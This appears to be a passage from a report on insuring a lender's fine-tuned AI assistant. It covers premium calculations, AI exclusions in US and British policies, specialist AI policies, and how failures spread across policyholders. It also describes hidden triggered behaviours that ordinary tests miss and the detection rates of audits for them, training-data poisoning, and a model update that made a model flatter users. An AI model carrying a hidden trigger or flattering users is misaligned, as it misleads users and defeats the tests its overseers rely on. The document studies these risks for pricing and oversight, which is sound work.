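The figures in this example are illustrative. A lender larger than the one in earlier examples has an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. The assistant passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. One failure in 200 leads to a claim, each claim costs the insurer $20,000, and expenses and profit take 35% of the premium. The adjustments for system, sector and accumulation all equal 1.

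| | Rule-of-three upper bound | Average with a Jeffreys prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Failures a year | 1,000 | 167 |
| Claims a year | 5 | 0.83 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $16,700 |
| Premium (expected loss ÷ 0.65) | $154,000 | $25,600 |

The same clean test report supports two prices that differ by a factor of six. The lower one is the better starting point because an expected loss should be an average, but it is not very reliable. Replacing its Jeffreys prior with a uniform one would double it to about $51,200. A single failure in testing would have tripled it to $76,900, so how the judging model scored one borderline answer could change the price by about $51,000. Before quoting a price, an underwriter should have a person read every answer that came close to failing.

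### Adding a hidden trigger

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a triggered behaviour the tests missed in the assistant will surface during the year and cost $5 million. The expected loss rises by 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. That is six times the expected cost of ordinary failures under the Jeffreys prior, and it raises the premium from $25,600 to about $179,500.

More tests of the same kind do not reduce the $100,000 expected loss from the hidden trigger, because the ordinary questions never include the trigger. With 30,000 clean answers instead of 3,000, the ordinary expected loss would fall from $16,700 to about $1,700. The lender would pay for ten times as much testing to reduce its total expected loss by 13%.

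An audit for hidden behaviour is different because it looks for the trigger. Assume that it detects 70% of models with such a behaviour and gives a false alarm for 10% of models without one. The chance that a model has the behaviour despite a clean audit is

(0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.68%

The added expected loss drops from $100,000 to about $34,000. Including ordinary failures, the total expected loss is about $50,400 and the premium is $77,600, or just under eight cents a conversation. The clean audit has saved the lender about $102,000 in premium, so the lender has a strong reason to pay for an audit.

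If the audit raises an alarm, the chance of a hidden behaviour rises to 12.5%, the expected loss from it to $625,000 and the full premium to about $987,000. Hardly any lender would pay that, and seven out of eight alarms would be false, so the sensible response is to investigate.

An audit reduces losses only if somebody repairs the faulty models or keeps them out of use. Otherwise, across a large group of applicants, the lower losses of those who pass and the higher losses of those who fail still average $100,000 each. If every alarm led to a complete repair, the average would drop to $30,000, and an audit would be worth up to $70,000 per applicant before counting the cost of investigating false alarms. Repairs that leave the trigger in place would save much less.

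### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time. The first row is the case above, with a Jeffreys prior and a clean audit.

| Assumption changed | Expected loss | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $50,400 | $77,600 |
| Ordinary failures priced at the upper bound | $133,800 | $205,800 |
| One claim per 20 failures | $200,400 | $308,300 |
| One claim per 2,000 failures | $35,500 | $54,500 |
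| 0.5% chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit | $25,000 | $38,500 |
| 10% chance before the audit | $195,200 | $300,400 |
| Hidden behaviour costs $20 million | $151,800 | $233,500 |
| Audit detects only 20% of hidden behaviours | $105,700 | $162,700 |

Nobody seems to have published data on three of the inputs: how many harmful chatbot answers lead to a claim, what share of companies' fine-tuned models have a triggered behaviour, and what such a behaviour costs when it surfaces. The first may be the easiest to learn, since a lender could compare its own logs with its complaints after a few months. For the second, somebody would need to audit a large sample of companies' fine-tuned models and publish all the results, including the clean ones.

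The audit's assumed 70% detection rate is somewhat higher than the rates researchers have measured, all of them in laboratory models. The best of those rates came from models built with known faults. With the 60% detection and 5% false alarms that one team reached, a clean result would leave an added loss of about $42,500 instead of $34,000. Two clean audits at the assumed accuracy would reduce the $34,000 to about $11,300 if their errors were independent. If both used the same auditing model, they would probably miss many of the same faults.

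The $20,000 claim cost is more reliable, because a lender can look at what it has paid for bad advice from staff. The lender should know the number of conversations from its logs, and the insurer should know its own expenses. So the parts of the calculation that look most precise affect the price least. An underwriter who gives a single premium of $77,600 should also show the board the range from $38,500 to $308,300.

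The premium also grows differently with use for the two kinds of loss. The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests charging for each request or decision, which suits ordinary failures because twice as many conversations should produce about twice as many claims. The chance that training planted a hidden behaviour does not depend on how many people use the model afterwards, so a lender that halves its traffic should not expect to halve that part of the premium.

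### Charging for bad years

An insurer that charged only the average, plus expenses and a normal profit, would still have to find $5 million in the rare year when the behaviour surfaced. A large insurer with many unrelated policies could absorb that. For one with a small and volatile set of policies, IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing* explains that premiums must cover losses at a higher level of confidence than the average. Xu and colleagues build this into their formula:

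premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR₉₅

Here θ is a percentage added to the expected loss, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the fraction of that average the insurer adds to the premium. In the example, after a clean audit, losses from the hidden behaviour alone average about $676,000 in the worst 5% of years. If λ were 0.1, the insurer would add $67,600, raising the premium from $77,600 to about $145,200. Without the audit, the extra charge would be $200,000, so a clean result saves more than in the simple calculation.

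No market data are available to set λ. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to allow for stress losses, expenses and the cost of capital. The example divides by 0.65, which is the same as multiplying by about 1.54. Both multipliers are assumptions and they are not strictly comparable, but a real insurer facing this much uncertainty would probably charge more than the premium in the example.

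### Deductibles, limits and declining the risk

Insurers can also change what they pay for. With a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer's share of a loss S is

min(max(S − D, 0), C)

A deductible of $10,000 per claim halves the cost of the ordinary claims in the example, from $16,700 a year to about $8,300. Its effect on the hidden behaviour's cost depends on the policy's wording. The deductible removes only $10,000 of the $5 million loss if the loss counts as one claim, but $2.5 million if it counts as 250 separate claims of $20,000.

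The wording of the limit matters in the same way. A limit of $1 million per claim would not reduce the insurer's payout on 250 claims of $20,000 each, so the insurer needs a limit on the total for the year. With a $1 million annual limit and the $10,000 deductible on every claim, the insurer's expected loss falls to about $15,100 and the premium to $23,200. In return for the lower premium, the lender keeps 70% of the expected loss, including $4 million of the $5 million loss if the hidden behaviour surfaces. That may be a poor bargain for a company that wanted insurance mainly against a loss of that size.

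Jia and colleagues expect this pattern of high premiums and low limits, and worry that it will leave heavy users of AI underinsured and make cover unaffordable for smaller companies. In their survey, over 70% of medium-sized and large firms said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for generative AI cover, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms did. A 10% increase on a $100,000 insurance bill is $10,000, which would not buy even the reduced cover in the example.

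Insurers should refuse to price some applications. Xu and colleagues argue that an agent with no fixed role cannot be insured, because its past behaviour does not predict what it will do next. Munich Re insists on a single specified task for much the same reason. An underwriter can test the role of an assistant that only answers questions about loans, but may not be able to do so for one that staff also use for legal letters, hiring and bookkeeping.

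An insurer should also decline if the applicant refuses access to the model and its training data. Without an audit, the underwriter has only an initial guess about hidden behaviour, and a price based on a guess encourages adverse selection. If an audit has raised an alarm, postponing the decision is fairer than refusing cover, because most alarms in the example are false.

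## Exclusions and cover in current policies

Whether a policy pays when the model fails depends on the clause that describes the losses the insurer will pay for, read together with the policy's definitions, exclusions and *endorsements*. An endorsement is a document attached to a policy that adds, removes or changes cover, and most of the new AI wording comes in this form. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that insurers may also narrow cover by revising a definition or a standard form, so a policy with no clause headed "AI exclusion" may still have lost its AI cover.

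### The end of silent AI cover

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If an AI system caused a kind of loss that the policy covered, the insurer could not refuse the claim on the grounds that AI had caused it. This is called *silent AI cover*, because the policy covers AI losses without mentioning them. *Affirmative cover* states explicitly that the policy insures AI losses.

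Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused huge losses, and companies claimed for some of them under policies that insurers hadn't priced for a cyberattack. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, then required its property reinsurance contracts to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly by 2020 (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects AI to follow the same course, but faster. He worries that AI can repeat one mistake on a large scale. For instance, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass thousands of defective items before anybody noticed.

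Silent cover is also a poor bargain for the policyholder. The lender pays no extra premium for it, but doesn't find out whether it is covered until it makes a claim.

### The three ISO endorsements

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most US general liability policies are based on. In January 2026, it introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI.

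| Endorsement | Policy it changes | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes libel, some invasions of privacy and some copyright infringement in advertisements. CG 35 08 is more likely to affect a firm that supplies fine-tuned assistants to other businesses than a lender that uses its own assistant.

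All three define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images or code (full text in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Both the lender's assistant and its base model plainly qualify. The word "responses" might also cover a credit-scoring model, which arguably creates a response when it returns a score, though few people would call it generative.

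The definition applies equally to a model that a company has tested thoroughly and one it has not tested at all. It also applies whether the company fine-tuned the model, wrote instructions for it or used it as supplied.

The exclusions are broad mainly because of the phrase "arising out of", which US courts often read as requiring only some causal connection rather than the main cause. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later injury, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

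The lender could face a similar dispute if the assistant drafts a letter that wrongly accuses a borrower of fraud, and an employee rewords half of it but keeps the accusation and sends it. The insurer would argue that the libel arose out of generative AI. The lender would answer that a person read the accusation and chose to send it. Courts usually interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve real ambiguity in the policyholder's favour, so the lender would have a case, but probably not a strong one. As of July, no leading decision had settled how courts will read these exclusions, according to the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

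The ISO wording doesn't specify who must be using the AI, so it could apply when somebody else's AI, such as a supplier's, contributed to the harm. Some insurers have written their own exclusions, which can be wider than ISO's in one respect and narrower in another. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that covers claims "in any way involving" generative AI, a looser connection than ISO requires. But it applies only to actual or alleged use "by the insured", so a supplier's use might fall outside it.

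ISO's explanation of the endorsements is a little awkward for insurers. PropertyCasualty360 describes them as clarifying that general liability policies never contemplated this exposure, but also says that attaching one will generally reduce cover. A policyholder with an older policy could cite the second statement to argue that the policy covered AI.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The US insurer W. R. Berkley has gone much further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. Fiduciary liability policies cover people who manage pension and benefit plans. All three types of policy cover many purely financial losses, which general liability policies mostly do not.

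Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, as quoted by the law firm Jones Day (2026). A credit-scoring model a lender has used for ten years would probably fall within the definition.

The exclusion also applies to the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, so a claim that the lender chose its training data carelessly would fall within it even if the claimant never mentioned the assistant's answers. According to the insurance-law blog Policyholder Pulse, it applies to statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. Insurance Journal reports that it also includes failure to notice that someone else's material was made with AI. If shareholders sued the lender's directors for describing the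 assistant as safe, a directors' policy with this exclusion would probably not pay.

Leung and colleagues checked 26 insurance products and exclusions against 55 AI threats. They judged that Berkley's exclusion removed cover for 39 of the threats and the ISO endorsements removed cover for three. These counts overstate the difference, because they include a threat under the ISO endorsements only when the wording directly named the kind of system involved. Leung and colleagues expect the endorsements to exclude more than that in practice.

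### How many policies have an exclusion

In most of the US, insurers file standard policy forms with state regulators before or when they start using them. Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, searched those filings up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 (about 58%) were in force.

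The 4,078 records come from a much smaller number of companies. An insurer that files one form nationwide creates about 50 records, so the total is equivalent to roughly 82 nationwide filings. Some of the filers are very large. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April.

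That headline goes beyond the evidence, because the thousands are filing records and nobody seems to have published a count of policies. Big "I", an association of US insurance agents, explains in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that insurers often file a form to keep it available and then attach it to only some customers' policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the launch, the co-founder of the AI insurance firm Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover to companies that lose it elsewhere.

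Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had approved over 41% of the AI exclusions filed between January and late April and rejected fewer than 1%, according to Big "I". The reasons for rejection included overly broad wording, poor definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI laws.

About 40% of those exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss has used up the limit of the policy beneath them. A company might therefore have AI cover for the first $1 million of an injury claim but none for the next $10 million, and a risk manager who reads only the first policy will miss the gap.

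### British insurers and affirmative wording

Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported in October that some British insurers were replacing implied AI cover with affirmative wording in their main commercial policies, while US insurers remained focused on exclusions. The two markets do differ, but only some British insurers have made the change, and several American ones now sell affirmative cover too. Lloyd's insurers also back much of the specialist AI cover sold in the US.

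British insurers have recently been told to end silent cover. Trout and colleagues want the Council of Lloyd's or the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, to do this again by setting a date by which policies must address AI. Such an order could produce exclusions as easily as affirmative cover, because either would make clear whether a policy covers AI risks.

### One assistant and four claims

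Suppose the lender's fine-tuned assistant causes four kinds of harm in one year. It tells a borrower that she can skip three payments, and she loses her van and $60,000 of work. It advises a man who can't afford heating to bring a charcoal barbecue indoors, and the fumes injure him. It falsely tells a borrower's guarantor that the borrower has a conviction for fraud. It repeats private account details from its training data to a stranger. The table shows how typical US policies might respond, although wordings vary.

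| Harm | General liability, no AI endorsement | With CG 40 47 | With CG 40 48 | Professional liability, no AI exclusion | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost van and work | Unlikely: the claim is for financial loss | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably pays | Unlikely |
| Injury from fumes | Probably pays | No | Probably pays | Often no: many policies exclude bodily injury | Unlikely |
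| False fraud claim | Probably pays | No | No | Possibly | Possibly, if it includes media liability |
| Leaked account details | Unlikely: many policies exclude data breaches | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Probably pays |

The ISO endorsements hardly affect the borrower who lost her van, because the general liability policy was unlikely to pay her even without them. The lender's largest exposure is to bad financial advice, so its professional policy matters most. If that policy contains Berkley's exclusion, no policy clearly covers the first claim.

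The injury from fumes shows how two policies can both exclude the same loss. CG 40 47 excludes it from the general liability policy, and the professional policy may exclude bodily injury because its insurer assumes general liability will pay. If it does, the lender bears the whole loss, even though each exclusion is reasonable by itself. Emergent misalignment could cause this kind of harm, since the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with heating.

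How the borrowers' lawyers frame a claim can also affect the outcome, because, as Fenwick points out, cover usually depends more on the legal nature of the claim than on the technology. If forty borrowers allege negligent advice, the professional policy would naturally pay. If they allege that the assistant gave worse advice to one ethnic group, the insurer may treat the same conversations as discrimination and look to a different clause or policy.

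### What professional and cyber policies still cover

Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of AI cover for now, because insurers treat AI as a new way of causing familiar losses such as data breaches and fraud. Cyber policies are much less useful when a model gives bad advice, because no one has broken into a system.

A cyber endorsement from AXA XL is closer to this subject. According to Life Insurance International, it covers companies that develop their own generative models against data poisoning and some claims over the use of copyrighted material. It could help a lender whose contractor was bribed to slip bad examples into the training data. It would probably not help if the model learned its bad advice from the lender's own old letters, because no attacker was involved. The lender should also get written confirmation that fine-tuning somebody else's model counts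 as developing its own.

Fenwick reports that some insurers now refuse to cover liability for AI output under professional policies, while others offer endorsements that affirm cover for it. If an endorsement affirms cover for only certain kinds of AI loss, an insurer may argue that the list is complete and that the policy doesn't cover any other AI loss.

On 2 December 2026, the cyber insurer Coalition announced a set of affirmative endorsements. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports that they confirm cover for AI used in technology, media and professional services. For technology companies, this includes liability to customers when AI output is wrong, such as when a customer sues because an AI product's performance has deteriorated over time. A bad round of fine-tuning could easily cause this. The lender is not a technology company, so it would need the version for other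 professional firms. Larger companies can also buy affirmative cover for AI incidents in Prime One, a cyber policy that Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* describes as built for organisations with revenue above $250 million.

A large company can fill remaining gaps with a *captive*, an insurer it owns. Fenwick suggests writing the captive's policy to pay when exclusions in the ordinary policies block a claim. The group still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance, so a captive is mainly a way to set money aside for future losses.

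### Specialist AI policies

Specialist policies name AI failure as the event that brings the cover into play. The table compares five of them, using public descriptions.

| Insurer or MGA | Main trigger | Limit or notable condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC | Failure of an AI agent | Up to $50 million; tied to an audit against AIUC-1 |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors, including invented facts | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
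| Munich Re (aiSure) | Performance below a guaranteed level | Needs a specified task and a measurable threshold |
| Testudo | Claims arising from generative AI output | The claim must arrive during the policy period |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Small and medium-sized US businesses; starts 1 January 2027 |

Leung and colleagues found that AIUC's public materials addressed 44 of their 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's 12. These counts are a poor guide to which policy is best, because the researchers gave credit whenever an insurer's public description named a threat. They say that checking the contracts would give much lower numbers. Munich Re's narrow cover may also be easier to claim on than broader cover, because the parties have agreed in advance how to measure failure.

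A trigger based on individual errors suits latent behaviour better than aiSure's trigger, which depends on the overall error rate. If a hidden fault ruins forty borrowers, each wrong answer could count as an error under a liability policy.

Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists what Testudo's policy covers: other people's financial losses from AI errors, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright claims and leaked data. That would include all four of the lender's claims. But before its launch, Testudo said that it would not insure developers and vendors that "customize or modify" foundation models to create a specific application. It expected its customers to be companies that use another supplier's AI system.

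A lender that fine-tunes a model for its own customers falls between those descriptions, because it sells no software but has modified a base model for a specific application. Testudo may have changed its position since it began underwriting in January 2026, so a broker should ask. Munich Re, by contrast, expressly accepts fine-tuned models.

Cowbell's policy, announced in November 2026, has the widest published trigger. Its definition of an AI Incident includes unsafe or inaccurate output, unstable behaviour, model drift, manipulation by an attacker, discrimination, and an AI tool exceeding its authority. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may also pay to investigate the incident, isolate the tool, preserve evidence and notify people who received bad output. Those first-party costs could be substantial for a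 lender that has to find every borrower who was told to skip payments.

The published list of liability claims under Cowbell's policy includes discrimination, copyright, bodily injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. That would leave out the borrower who lost her van. However, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of the company's examples, in which an AI bookkeeper files tax returns using old rates and clients sue over penalties and interest, which are financial losses. The lender should ask Cowbell to state in the policy that it covers such losses.

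When assessing applicants, Cowbell looks at how they monitor their AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what governs their use. These criteria suit agents that can move money, but none directly addresses what a model learned in training. A lender that keeps good logs might therefore score well even if it trained its model on a badly contaminated dataset.

Cowbell sells the policy on a *non-admitted* basis, meaning the insurer providing it is not licensed in the ordinary way in the customer's state. Such insurers have more freedom over wording and price, which helps with an unfamiliar risk, but state guarantee funds usually do not pay claims if the insurer fails.

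Many liability policies also count legal costs towards the limit. If the lender has $3 million of cover and spends $1 million on its defence, only $2 million remains for damages. Forty borrowers who each lost $60,000 would be owed $2.4 million, which is $400,000 more than the remaining cover.

### Retraining, known defects and intentional acts

Insurers generally do not publish the full contracts for specialist AI policies. Before signing, the lender should check how its policy deals with a few events that are particularly likely with a fine-tuned model.

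If the policy schedule lists the assistant by version, the policy may not cover the model after the lender retrains it in June. A reference to "model drift" might not help, since retraining changes the model itself. The lender needs the definition of the insured system to include later versions, perhaps on condition that each passes the agreed tests.

Insurers and policyholders can also disagree about when an error happened. An *occurrence* policy pays for injury that happens during the policy period, whenever the claim is made. A *claims-made* policy, such as Testudo's, pays for claims made during the period, and often excludes errors committed before a set "retroactive date". Suppose that date is 1 January 2026, the lender trained its model in November 2025, and the assistant gave its first harmful answer in March 2026. The insurer could refuse to pay by arguing that the error was the training,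 while the lender could argue that it was the answer. Defining the error in the policy as the output that harmed the claimant would prevent this dispute.

Policies also commonly exclude problems the policyholder knew about before cover began. Careful testing makes this exclusion more dangerous for the policyholder. If a lender finds 20 harmful answers among 2,000 test questions, it knows that its model sometimes gives harmful answers, and an insurer could later argue that every bad answer came from a known defect. The exclusion should apply only to a specific fault that a named manager knew about and could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. The lender should also disclose the test results when it applies, which makes it much harder for the insurer to object to them later.

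Insurers wrote exclusions for intentional acts with people in mind. A misaligned model may give a borrower a false answer that looks like a deliberate attempt to mislead, and an insurer might argue that this is intentional deception. The argument should fail because the law does not treat a model as a person with intentions, but the policy can easily rule it out by limiting the exclusion to deliberate wrongdoing by directors or senior managers, established by a final court judgment. The policy should also still cover the lender if a junior employee secretly poisons the training data.

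Leung and colleagues note that liability insurance has always excluded intentional misrepresentation, so such wording will not protect a company that lies about its testing. They found no policy that affirmatively covered exaggerated claims about AI, and none that affirmatively covered *shadow AI*, meaning tools that staff use without the company's approval. If a lender's branch fine-tunes its own assistant without telling head office, the lender may have no insurance for what the assistant does.

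### Failures of the base model

Insurers are particularly worried about one accumulation risk, a fault at a large model provider. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". None of the 26 products and exclusions they examined covers such losses across many policyholders. It is less clear whether a single policyholder, such as a lender, could claim for its own share of the damage, as neither AIUC's public materials nor a standard cyber policy settles the question.

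Trout and colleagues recommend an exclusion for upstream failures. It works well enough for an outage, because everyone can see that the provider's servers stopped. It also works when the provider issues a faulty update and unmodified copies of the model start giving the same wrong answer everywhere.

Fine-tuning makes the exclusion much harder to apply, because every answer from the fine-tuned model depends partly on the base model. If the exclusion applies to all losses "arising out of" the base model, an insurer could use it to refuse almost any claim involving a fine-tuned assistant.

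It is also unclear what should count as a failure. The EMERGE experiments showed that harmful data can badly affect one base model and hardly change another. If the lender trains a susceptible model on an archive that contains bad advice, the model may have worked exactly as documented until then. It would be a stretch to call its susceptibility a failure by the provider, even though it helps to explain the loss.

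The parties could test the base model by asking it each claimant's question. If 40 borrowers lost $60,000 each, and the base model gives 12 of them the same harmful answer as the fine-tuned model did, the amount the insurer pays depends on the policy wording.

| The policy excludes | Likely payment on $2.4 million of losses |
| --- | --- |
| Any loss arising out of the base model | Possibly nothing |
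| Losses that the unmodified base model would also have caused | $1.68 million, for 28 borrowers |
| Losses caused solely by the base model | Probably all $2.4 million, because the lender's data, instructions or filters contributed to each answer |

The middle wording seems the fairest, but it relies on evidence that may be gone if the provider has withdrawn the original version. Because a model's answers vary, the parties would also have to agree how many times to ask each question and whether to include the lender's instructions and template. An insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing evidence should help the lender, though possibly only after an expensive dispute.

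Another solution is to limit the exclusion to the accumulation of losses that insurers fear. It could apply only when the same fault in unmodified copies of a base model causes losses at several unrelated companies. An isolated failure caused by the lender's data would then stay insured. But the lender's cover would depend partly on what happened at other companies, and the lender might not know for months whether it was covered.

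### Are exclusions a correction or a retreat?

Insurers have a reasonable case for excluding AI from general policies. They never charged for the risk, have almost no record of what it costs, and might face many losses at once. Lam argues that without exclusions, some underwriters would refuse to insure the customer at all. A shop that uses a chatbot would then also lose its cover for injuries caused by wet floors and falling shelves. On this view, CG 40 47 lets insurers keep covering the risks they understand.

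AI-related lawsuits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. This increase supports the case for pricing AI separately, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned assistants because the largest categories were patent claims, copyright claims and privacy-related personal injury.

The objection to exclusions is that they leave businesses without cover when they most need it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions, and another in which more than 90% wanted insurance tailored to AI. They accept that exclusions may be necessary, but argue that relying on blanket exclusions and low limits gives up the chance to build a working market.

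Exclusions could also stop insurers from learning how many harmful answers lead to claims and what those claims cost, which are two of the least certain numbers in the premium calculation. Silent cover is not much better. If the lender's insurer pays the borrower under an ordinary professional policy, it may record the loss as negligent advice without noting that a fine-tuned model gave the advice. Affirmative cover produces more useful records because someone has to establish that AI was involved.

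Trout and colleagues think AI changes too quickly for insurers to follow their usual method of offering a little cover, collecting data and then expanding. Even good records of claims over 2024 models would do little to help insurers estimate how often a 2027 model will fail. They would still help insurers estimate what a court will award a borrower who loses her van, because such awards change much more slowly than models do.

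Whether exclusions amount to a retreat depends largely on whether companies can buy the excluded cover elsewhere. When ISO first addressed cyber losses in general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. Rosanes reports that in August 2026 no ordinarily licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product that filled the equivalent gap for AI. Coalition's December endorsements and Cowbell's new policy appear to be narrowing the gap, although neither has a claims record yet.

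The exclusions also differ in how much harm they do. Removing AI from general liability is defensible, since that policy was never the natural place to insure most bad advice. An absolute exclusion in a professional policy is much harder to justify, because the lender loses cover for its main business when it starts using AI to do it.

Michael Phillips of Coalition argues that existing cyber and technology policies should cover AI explicitly, rather than leaving it unmentioned or moving it to separate policies. This approach suits Coalition, which sells those policies, but it would leave fewer gaps in cover between insurers. McMullin expects competition to push some insurers the same way, since a policy with a sweeping AI exclusion is less attractive to a business that uses AI every day.

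Insuraviews predicts that some exclusions will be blanket, while others will restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can audit. Under the second kind, the lender would have to list the fine-tuned assistant by name and give the insurer its training and test records. The insurer could then exclude the unapproved model in the branch office while still covering the assistant it had examined.

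## Managing changes, shared failures and claims during the policy

An insurer that covers the lender's assistant has examined one version of it, in one use, on one date. If the policy starts in January, by December the lender may have retrained the model twice, switched to a new base model and let the assistant change repayment dates as well as answer questions. Policyholders usually don't have to report such changes during the year unless the policy requires it, so the insurer must decide in advance which ones matter.

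### Which changes to report and retest

The table lists suggested rules for a system like the lender's. They are based on judgement, because insurers have no claims data showing which changes lead to losses.

| Change | When to report it | What to test again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor edits to instructions, or new documents of a familiar kind | In a quarterly summary | The lender's own set of standard questions |
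| Any further fine-tuning | Before launch | The full comparison with the base model, plus an audit for hidden behaviour if the data come from a new source |
| A new or retired base model | When the provider gives notice | Everything |
| Weaker filters or safety settings | Before the change | Refusals and red teaming |
| New powers or a new group of customers | Before the change | The new use, with fresh underwriting |
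| More conversations of the same kind | In a quarterly summary | Nothing extra |
| A fault that a data supplier or provider has disclosed | At once | That fault, in the live format |

Even a small round of fine-tuning should be on the list, because the Qwen3-8B experiments suggest that a little more weight drift can cause most of the damage.

The tester should compare each new version with the base model as well as with the version before it. Suppose the base model gives 6 harmful answers to 2,000 questions, and the number rises to 10, 15 and then 20 over three rounds of training. Chance could easily explain any one of those increases, but probably not the whole rise from 6 to 20.

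Trout and colleagues suggest repeating performance evaluations or red teaming about once a quarter and the full audit once a year, with time for repairs between two rounds of auditing. But if the lender retrains the model the day after a quarterly test, the new version could handle 50,000 conversations before the next test.

The policy also has to specify what happens when a new version fails its tests or the lender reports it late. It would be better to suspend cover for the new version and continue it for the old one, so that the lender can go back to a model the insurer has already accepted. Cancelling all cover would give the lender a strong reason to keep quiet. An urgent security fix needs an exception, perhaps a week's cover while the tests run.

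### What usage data can add

A lender that forgets to report a change may still leave signs of it in its provider's records. Trout and colleagues want insurers to receive records that include the model version in use, whether the provider's content filter is on, how often it blocks requests, and which tools the model calls. The provider could also sort outputs into broad categories. If financial advice grew from 2% of the assistant's answers to 15%, the insurer would know that the use had expanded, regardless of what the lender wrote on its application.

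Such data provide little evidence about latent behaviour. Trout and colleagues point out that an agent can look healthy while producing plausible wrong answers. If the model politely tells a borrower to skip three payments, the filter won't block the message, which will fall into the same category as good advice about arrears.

Sharing the conversations also raises a privacy objection, because they contain borrowers' debts, addresses and sometimes illnesses. Sharing only totals removes most of the problem, though a category with three people in it may still identify somebody. As a compromise, the lender could run a judging model over a sample of conversations on its own servers and send the insurer only the counts. The insurer would then need to test the judging model from time to time on known harmful answers.

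The commercial objections are harder to meet. Request volumes can reveal a product launch or a failing business line, and a policyholder may fear that its insurer will use the data to raise the price or contest a claim. The provider also has a stake in any claim, because the insurer may want to blame the provider's model for the loss, and the provider's own records would be part of the evidence. A sensible contract would limit the data to a short list, bar its use for other purposes, and give the lender a copy of everything the insurer receives.

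A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no provider to supply any of this, so the insurer must rely on the lender's logs.

### How one defect becomes many claims

Usage data would also help an insurer see which policyholders share a dependency. In 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it about a week later. Trout and colleagues use this example to show how one provider's decision can affect every business that relies on its model. A fine-tuned copy of an older version might avoid a bad update, but it would keep any flaws that version already had.

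Training data can link policyholders just as closely. If a consultancy sells the same 5,000 practice conversations to 30 lenders, and the conversations give bad advice on arrears, all 30 lenders' assistants may learn to give that advice. The assistants could also acquire a trait that no reader can see in the conversations, most easily if they share a base model with the model that wrote them. A supplier that does the fine-tuning itself can also repeat a mistake by using the same faulty grader or excessively high learning rate for every client.

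Even the planned retirement of a base model can create accumulation. When a provider withdraws the model, all its customers have to move in the same few weeks, and their test results expire together. Testers will be busiest then because every insurer will need them at once.

Spreading policies across industries and countries does little to protect an insurer from shared failures. A hurricane insurer can limit the number of houses it covers on one coast, but a bank in Ohio and a clinic in Spain may use the same model. Asia Insurance Review describes a report by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurance firm Armilla that makes this point about compromised training data in widely used models. Leung and colleagues add that there is no obvious scale for the severity of a faulty model, as there is for hurricanes.

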